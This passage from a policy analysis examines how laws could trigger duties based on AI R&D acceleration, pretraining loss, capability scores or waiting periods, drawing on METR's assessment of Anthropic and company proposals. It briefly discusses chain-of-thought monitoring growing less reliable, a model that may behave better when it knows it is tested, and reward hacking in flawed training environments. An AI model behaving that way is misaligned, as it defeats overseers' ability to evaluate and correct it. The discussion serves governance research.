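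acceleration factor = 2/3 × (labor speedup)^0.55 + 1/3.

Under this formula, the factor is about 1.75 if researchers work four times faster and 2 if they work 5.3 times faster. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

The table applies the formula to four estimates of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work with AI. Two come from Redwood and Kwa. The third is the median answer in a staff poll that Anthropic published in *When AI builds itself*. The fourth comes from informal staff reports cited in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

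| Estimate | Labor speedup | Factor with exponent 0.3 | Factor with exponent 0.55 | Factor with exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's guess, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Informal staff reports, November 2026 | 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

A company and a regulator could agree that researchers work four times faster and still disagree about whether overall progress has more than doubled in speed. Published estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double it vary widely. Redwood's figure is about 5 times, or about 8 under a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Cotra's rough estimate is 10, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a company uses them up. According to Redwood, Anthropic's figure was roughly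 ten times the uplift the company had observed, which would be about 40 if that uplift is the one measured by the staff poll. A legal trigger based on labor productivity would depend on which of these figures the legislature chose.

### Surveys and trials of productivity

The labor figures themselves are also uncertain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

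Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how unreliable such answers can be, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

A randomized trial avoids this problem. Researchers randomly choose which of a developer's tasks are done with AI and which without, then compare the times. This is the closest anyone comes to observing how fast people work without AI, but such trials are getting harder to run. Kwa recounts that METR could not run a trial to measure the gain because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. METR also expects trials to become more expensive, because tasks done without AI take increasingly longer than tasks done with it.

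In METR's trial in early 2025, sixteen open-source developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. But the gap between what the developers believed and what they achieved is still a reason to distrust surveys, especially now that nobody can easily check them against a trial.

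One alternative is to study what AI agents did. METR's *Notes* list an attempt by Amy Deng to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains, using 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by METR's technical staff. A regulator could ask for such transcripts without making anyone stop using AI, but the transcripts would not establish how valuable the work was.

Anthropic's staff poll has the same weaknesses as other surveys. In March 2026, the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its most powerful model at the time, than without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood objected that the public couldn't tell what the figure meant. Three readings are possible:

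- Each employee is as useful as one who does everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings.
- The company is as productive as one with four times as many employees.
- Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first would be a much larger change than the other two. Adding people helps less than speeding up the existing ones, because a larger group needs more coordination. Last week's tasks also included some that nobody would have attempted without AI.

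METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier company survey also provided little evidence about risk, because it was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Such a mistake matters little in a voluntary report, but it could decide a case if a legal duty depended on the survey's result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

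The alternative is to measure progress directly rather than infer it from productivity. Anthropic let METR attempt this in 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

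METR publicly relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

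The result depends on choices that a court might find hard to settle. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR thought the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its own data suggested, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

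*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 until Anthropic's recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The difference is small, but someone with access only to released models would have missed that part of the acceleration.

Anthropic's best models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of benchmarks, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Under a law that relied on a fixed set of tests, progress might therefore appear to slow down just as it sped up.

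METR's figure of 2 compares the current pace with an earlier one, whereas the acceleration factor compares it with the pace Anthropic would have today without AI. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. On that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so the acceleration factor is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The true factor is probably a little higher, because AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period. Still, a law might bind Anthropic if it used the historical comparison but not if it used the acceleration factor.

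### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

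Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor would learn a lot from a list of the methods that had worked best. But withholding the list means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about the most important evidence, and METR depends on companies for future access. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

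Anthropic's own statements show how uncertain the size of the speedup was. In April 2026, the company called its acceleration "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI, as Kwa notes. In its public risk report of August, it acknowledged a large speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

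The August statement was a defensible reading of uncertain data that happened to put the company below a threshold, and nothing suggests it was false. If a burdensome legal duty applied at 2, every developer would have a reason to choose a defensible reading that put it below 2.

Independent forecasters did no better than the company at first. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood was right that Anthropic's poll was poor evidence, but METR's later estimate suggests that Greenblatt's forecast was too low. Legislators who set a threshold far above the current estimate could likewise be wrong to assume that they have years before anyone reaches it.

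### Anthropic's three measures

Two months before METR's assessment, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that developers could publish without estimating the acceleration factor. The figures cover the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also reported its own results and said it planned to give several independent evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

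The first measure is the most relevant to a trigger. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), puts the share of research and development led by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at 26%. Such a figure describes work that took place, so nobody has to estimate what the company would have achieved without AI.

But the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would give a speedup factor of only 1.35. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true factor is higher, but the share doesn't show by how much. The share also depends on what counts as leading the work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, but writing code is different from leading research. A company that wanted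 to report a lower share could have an employee approve each step and call the work human-led.

The other two measures help show whether acceleration is dangerous and what makes it possible. A company whose agents do half its research under close supervision is safer than one whose agents do a quarter of it unobserved. Compute allocation is useful mainly because auditors can check it. Dean and Larsen argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that extra safeguards could limit the error in such an audit to about 6%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

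### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

Some developers have already set acceleration thresholds for themselves, and legislators could borrow their wording. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 includes one. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when the cause is plausibly automated research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

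The word "plausible" makes this threshold easier to meet than one that requires proof of the cause. Even so, informed readers disagree about whether Anthropic has met it. In its November filing for a public share offering, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

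OpenAI chose a much higher number. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "critical" level for AI self-improvement if it could work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helped produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. A lower level, "high", applied once a model helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

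Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set a threshold for accelerated research that applied when the use of AI had made progress substantially faster than historical rates, but it gave no figure for how much faster.

A developer progressing at three times its old pace would therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on what the company meant by "substantially". OpenAI compared progress with 2024, while Anthropic's baseline is its fastest sustained rate from before AI made much difference. Anthropic's baseline is harder to exceed because an unusually fast early period raises it permanently.

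The consequences vary just as much. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold called for stronger protection against theft and a review of safeguards before large-scale internal use. All three companies make the first judgment about their own models. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group advises and the leadership decides. Outsiders like METR can disagree in public, but they can't impose the consequences.

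State law could make some of these promises enforceable, because large frontier developers have to follow the frameworks they publish, but only if the company included the threshold in the framework that the law covers. A prosecutor would then have to use data held by the company to prove both that progress had doubled and that AI was plausibly the reason.

### A line at 2 as a legal trigger

If a legislature adopted Anthropic's number and required every covered developer to pause once its acceleration factor passed 2, people with the same facts could easily disagree about whether a developer had to pause. The statute would have to specify which tasks count, which benchmarks measure them, what the baseline is and how long the faster pace must last. It would also need a rule for adding new tests as the old ones became too easy.

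Measuring the factor also takes time. In the earlier example, Developer A's factor rises from 1.2 to 3 during 2027 and passes 2 around June 11. But an index of benchmark scores changes only when there is a new model to test, so officials might have to average over a year. If A's factor was 1.2 throughout 2026, its twelve-month average wouldn't reach 2 until about December 10, when the factor itself would be about 2.9. An investigation as long as METR's would take another eleven weeks.

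Uncertainty widens this gap. METR's central estimate is 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, or 65% to 150% of that estimate. If officials could estimate A's current factor with the same relative precision, the top of their range would pass 2 in late January, but the bottom would still be 1.95 on December 31. The duty would begin in January, in June or not at all in 2027, depending on how much certainty the law required.

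An American regulator in an ordinary civil case has to show only that a fact is more likely than not. By the autumn, it could easily meet that standard against A. Its chances against Anthropic on METR's public evidence would be close to even, since the benchmark estimate is 1.9 and the overall judgment is "around" 2. Anthropic would probably hire experts who preferred the analysis that gives 1.4.

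A developer could also influence the result before any dispute began. It could test its strongest internal models late. It could also raise the baseline by arguing that its early progress had been faster than anyone realized, or attribute the speedup to better chips or talented new staff. None of this would require lying, because METR itself lists non-AI causes and an unusually slow earlier period as reasons its estimate might be too high.

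The trigger also needs a rule for which companies it covers. A small startup with a poor first year could easily double its rate of progress by learning to use AI well, without coming near the frontier. Legislators could limit the duty to companies above a compute or spending threshold, but Developer C would then escape the duty again if its models stayed below the threshold.

### Estimates in other areas of law

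A measured trigger is still possible, because the law often depends on things that nobody can observe. When one company breaks a contract with another, a court may have to estimate how much profit the victim would have made if the contract had been kept. The rate of AI progress without AI's help would likewise be an estimate of something that didn't happen. In contract cases, judges hear experts from both sides and choose a figure.

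Banking is a closer parallel. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and those estimates help determine how much capital they must hold. Like AI developers, the banks have the data and most of the expertise, so supervisors approve the models and inspect how banks use them. Some banks still produced suspiciously low estimates, so in 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the result from a standard formula.

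The same approach could work for AI. A developer could estimate its acceleration with its own method, while the regulator calculated a cruder figure with a standard method, fixed in advance and applied to every developer. If the standard method gave 2.2, the developer couldn't report less than a set fraction of that. The cruder figure would sometimes be wrong, but the developer would at least know how the regulator would calculate it.

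Measuring the acceleration of AI research differs from these cases in two important ways. A court can take years to estimate lost profits, and the delay adds little beyond legal costs, but a duty to pause AI research is useful only if it begins while the acceleration is still going on. Supervisors can also test a bank's model against decades of loan defaults, whereas the most detailed outside assessment of research acceleration covers one company and a little over one year of faster progress. The comparison is a good argument for allowing estimates in AI law, but a weaker one for basing a severe and immediate duty on a single number.

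### A duty to measure and disclose

An uncertain estimate matters much less if crossing the line only brings more scrutiny. A pause that starts by mistake could cost a developer billions of dollars, and one that starts too late could be dangerous, while an unnecessary report takes some staff time. A legislature could therefore use METR's range to set two duties. A developer that could not rule out a factor above 2 would have to let outside evaluators in and report to the regulator more often. It would have to stop or slow down only if nearly the whole range was above 2. On METR's figures, Anthropic would face the extra scrutiny but would not have to stop or slow down.

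Someone has to estimate the acceleration before stricter duties can depend on it, so the duty to measure can't itself wait for acceleration. It would have to apply to all covered developers from the start, at fixed intervals. This would answer the weaker form of the criticism, because a developer's obligations would grow as its research sped up, even if it released nothing and trained no larger models.

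METR's experience suggests what the law would need to include:

- Developers should report scores for internal models as well as released ones, using a method fixed before the results are known.
- Surveys should ask about the value of work instead of its speed. METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than individual staff.
- The regulator should see the evidence without redactions, even if the public version leaves out details that would help competitors.
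- Evaluators should have a legal right of access, so that criticizing one company doesn't cost them the next assignment.

The third point would have made the largest difference in November. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and endorses a suggestion to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A subpoena can reveal one company's position once, while a standing duty to report would give officials a series of figures from several companies. Officials could learn from the trend even if each figure were uncertain. If the same method gave 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 in successive half-years, a regulator could be fairly sure that research was speeding up without knowing the exact factor.

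Disclosure also has drawbacks. A rising figure might attract investors and encourage competitors to hand more of their research to AI. A regulator that held the unredacted evidence would be an attractive target for spies. Companies would also have less reason to cooperate if the result could trigger stricter duties. Anthropic cooperated openly in 2026, but crossing the threshold then had no direct consequence under these laws.

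The method works best for Developer A, which trains many models and has years of earlier scores for comparison. Developer B could produce the same evidence from its internal models, because the calculation doesn't require sales or releases, but only if the law covered B and gave evaluators access. Developer C might have trained only two or three comparable models, so its estimated range could be wide enough to include both no acceleration and acceleration by a factor of 4. A rule that applied whenever a developer couldn't rule out a factor above 2 would then cover C mainly because C had so little data.

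## Capability scores and pretraining loss as triggers

Estimating a company's rate of progress requires a record of many models, which a company like Developer C may not have. A law could instead require that each model be tested when its training ends, and impose duties once a model can do certain things. This trigger would apply regardless of what the model cost to train or whether anyone outside the company could use it.

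The case for testing models directly became stronger in December 2026. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outsiders had estimated about 10^27 for leading models. California doesn't require a transparency report for the release of a model below 10^26, however capable the model is.

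OpenAI and Anthropic agree that the industry needs a better measure than training compute. They disagree about whether it should be pretraining loss.

### How pretraining loss works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss shows how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. Suppose a test text has N tokens, and the model gave the token that actually came next the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN. Then

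loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

perplexity = e^loss.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a text, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is the average of these, 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect model would assign every correct token a probability of 1, giving a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

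OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, has a loss of 0.761. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

A loss figure means little unless we know what text the model was tested on and how it divides text into tokens. Code is more predictable than poetry, so it tends to give a lower loss. Tokenization matters because loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. A law could avoid both problems by requiring every developer to measure loss per character on the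 same text.

### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a stated milestone.

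Pretraining loss has several advantages as a trigger. It summarizes a model's broad ability in one number, and unlike scores on most benchmarks, it doesn't reach its limit after a year or two. A developer also knows the loss before reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, in which some of the more dangerous behavior may develop. Developers can forecast a large model's loss from those of smaller models, so a company could often tell before a training run whether the model would cross a legal threshold.

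OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki warned that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because models with better pretraining, and therefore lower loss, can do more without writing anything down. He also called for "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

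A statute based on the November proposal would have to define both the limit and the milestone, and the milestone is harder to define. A legislature could require, for example, that a developer's monitoring catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts. But meeting that requirement would show only that the monitoring works on the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of.

Choosing the limits would also be hard. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that the company expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

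### Anthropic's figures for unreleased models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which includes three unreleased models. The table combines some of those loss figures, as 机器之心 reports them, with the models' scores on AECI, the benchmark index METR used in its assessment.

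| Model | Status | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Released June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Released October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Released June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Strongest released model | 0.237 | 179.4 |
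| Internal model, August 2026 | Unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | Unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A law that tested only released models would miss the November model, Anthropic's strongest in-house model, which scores 6.9 points higher than anything the company sells. Between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gained about 16 points a year, so 6.9 points is more than five months of progress at that pace.

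Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Readers therefore can't use these figures to rank one company against the other.

### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The three Sonnet models in the table have nearly the same loss, yet the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. OpenAI's models show the same pattern:

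| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit on loss would therefore have missed the rise of reasoning models.

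Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, published in early 2025, made a related criticism of compute thresholds. It argued that AI laws rested on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to better models, just as companies were turning to reasoning methods. It also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". The 2026 loss curves are evidence against this, but the criticism of laws based only on pretraining still holds.

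Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to the model gradually near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change this step, or train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. The measured loss would be higher, but the model might be just as strong after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing. By contrast, to get a lower capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

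An auditor could make such tricks harder by setting a standard procedure, including how training must end before anyone measures the loss. But the procedure would need to be revised whenever training methods changed, and a company might change its methods for good reasons.

Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. A company could train a small, cheap base model and make up for its weakness with intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. If a reward is badly designed, the model can learn to pursue a high score instead of what its developers intended. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

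Kaplan supports this argument with an automated audit of misaligned behavior in four models that went through the same round of later training. The scores (lower is better) improved as the base models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better during the audit than it otherwise would.

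Another weakness of the comparison is that it varies the strength of the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that more reinforcement learning makes a model worse. It is also hard to weigh against Pachocki's concern about monitoring, because Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more without a visible chain of thought. He responds that the models used to detect misbehavior will get stronger too.

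A limit on loss also wouldn't stop research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A developer held at a loss of 0.70 for six months might then go straight to 0.60 when the limit was lifted.

Most of these objections apply to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed loss "and other measurements". The disagreement is therefore about how much weight to give loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies to test unreleased models, with access similar to employees'. Both companies have agreed to host such evaluators.

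### Capability indices and tests of research skill

Indices such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* typically estimate an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and choose the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where k shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If k is 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and one 40 points above it should score 98%. The benchmark can then hardly distinguish the second model from a better one, so the index needs harder benchmarks.

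Index makers routinely replace old tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes a competing index, lists nine current tests and 14 "legacy" ones. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A statute that set a limit of 165 points would have to specify the index and version. Claude Fable 5.1 would fall below that limit on Epoch AI's scale, where it scores 164, but above it on Anthropic's, where it scores 174.6.

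The choice of benchmarks also affects which models a limit covers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A limit of 165 on the overall index would therefore cover Astra but not Fable 5.1, and the same limit on the software index would do the reverse. The software index is probably more relevant to AI research.

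Other tests measure research skill more directly. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent ten hours on one chip to improve a small language model through further training. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the score rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 41.8% for Fable 5 by August 2026.

But scores on this kind of test depend on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself and 44.7% inside Locus, a research system from Intology. If a law set a limit of 40%, Opus 5 would exceed it inside Locus but not by itself. A regulator could require testers to use the best available software, but an outside company might release something better a month after the test.

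### Did Mythos Preview mark a jump?

People who accept the same scores can still disagree about the trend. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fitted two straight lines to its models' scores, with a break where the pace seemed to change. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. The later break leaves very few models on the steep line, so Mythos Preview's score largely determines the slope.

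The cause was also disputed. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human work rather than AI help, but it considered the details too sensitive to publish. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspected larger or better pretraining. Both explanations could be true, since people may have found the better pretraining methods. Kaplan's later loss figures fit this, falling from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview.

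Later evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was not an exception. It could reasonably have been taken for one when Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after it, because Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend line. But from Fable 5 in June to the internal model in November, Anthropic's scores rose 16.4 points in five months, or about 39 a year. This somewhat overstates the pace, because Fable 5 existed before its release, but the pace is still far above 16 a year. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, which suggests that the change began before Mythos Preview.

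A faster rise in capability scores also doesn't prove that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds an earlier acceleration of 90% in April 2024, when models could do little research by themselves. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

Loss and capability scores can also show different rates of progress over the same period. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. A regulator who treated loss as a direct measure of research speed would have greatly overestimated the acceleration.

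### Testing models that nobody sells

A series of limits on loss would still respond to faster research better than a series of compute thresholds. Suppose a law required a new safety review each time a developer's loss fell by another 0.05. A review would be due about every 27 months at OpenAI's earlier pace, and in less than four months at its 2026 pace. Better training methods would bring the reviews forward even if the company used no more compute and released nothing. The weaker form of the criticism would then be false for Developer A, as long as its progress lowered its pretraining loss.

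However, the reviews would come just as quickly if A had bought more chips and its AI had contributed nothing. This may be acceptable if the law is meant to control dangerous models, since a model is equally dangerous however its developer built it. It is a bigger problem if the law is meant to control the speedup itself. Two companies could have identical models, with one using 10,000 copies for research and the other only selling access to customers. Their acceleration factors might be 3 and 1.2, but their test results would be the same.

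Capability tests could cover Developers B and C, which no release rule does, but only if they were compulsory before internal use. The law would also have to specify which companies must run them. A rule for every company would burden thousands of small firms, while a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt C again. A compromise would be to require only a standard test above a much lower compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations. C's training runs use 5 × 10^25 operations, well above that threshold, and the test would cost little compared with the $70 million that C spends on a run.

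Scores near the limit would still cause disputes. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. That range is as wide as the gap between Anthropic's best released model and its best internal one. A legislature could reduce disputes by basing the duty on the top of the range, but the law would then cover some models that were really below the limit.

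The developer usually runs the tests, which is a bigger problem for B than for A. Kaplan's argument that looking weak would hurt a company depends on the company having customers, who would notice a poor product, and B has none. B could test its model with basic software, report the low score and keep the better software for its own researchers. An outside evaluator with access to B's systems could compare the test with how B's staff use the model. The evaluator would have to return regularly, because B could add months of reinforcement learning after the test without changing the pretraining loss.

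## Waiting periods and caps on research compute

A capability test can't distinguish a company that uses its models for research from one that only sells access to them. Two kinds of proposal from late 2026 would treat these companies differently because they restrict the research itself. A waiting period keeps a new model out of AI research for a fixed time after training ends. A compute cap limits how much of its computing power a developer can use to make models more capable. Neither rule requires estimating an acceleration factor.

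### Amodei's speed limit

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader control over the pace of frontier AI. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

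Amodei's speed limit is meant to separate ordinary uses of AI in research from dangerous ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main passages. Amodei points out that companies have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Under his proposal, a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

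Anthropic also adopted a shorter experimental wait of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei said this delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier. It is separate from a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

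### How a wait limits the number of generations

Suppose each model has to wait w days before it can help to build the next one, and building the next one then takes t days. A full cycle lasts w + t days, so the number of generations in a year can't exceed

365 / (w + t).

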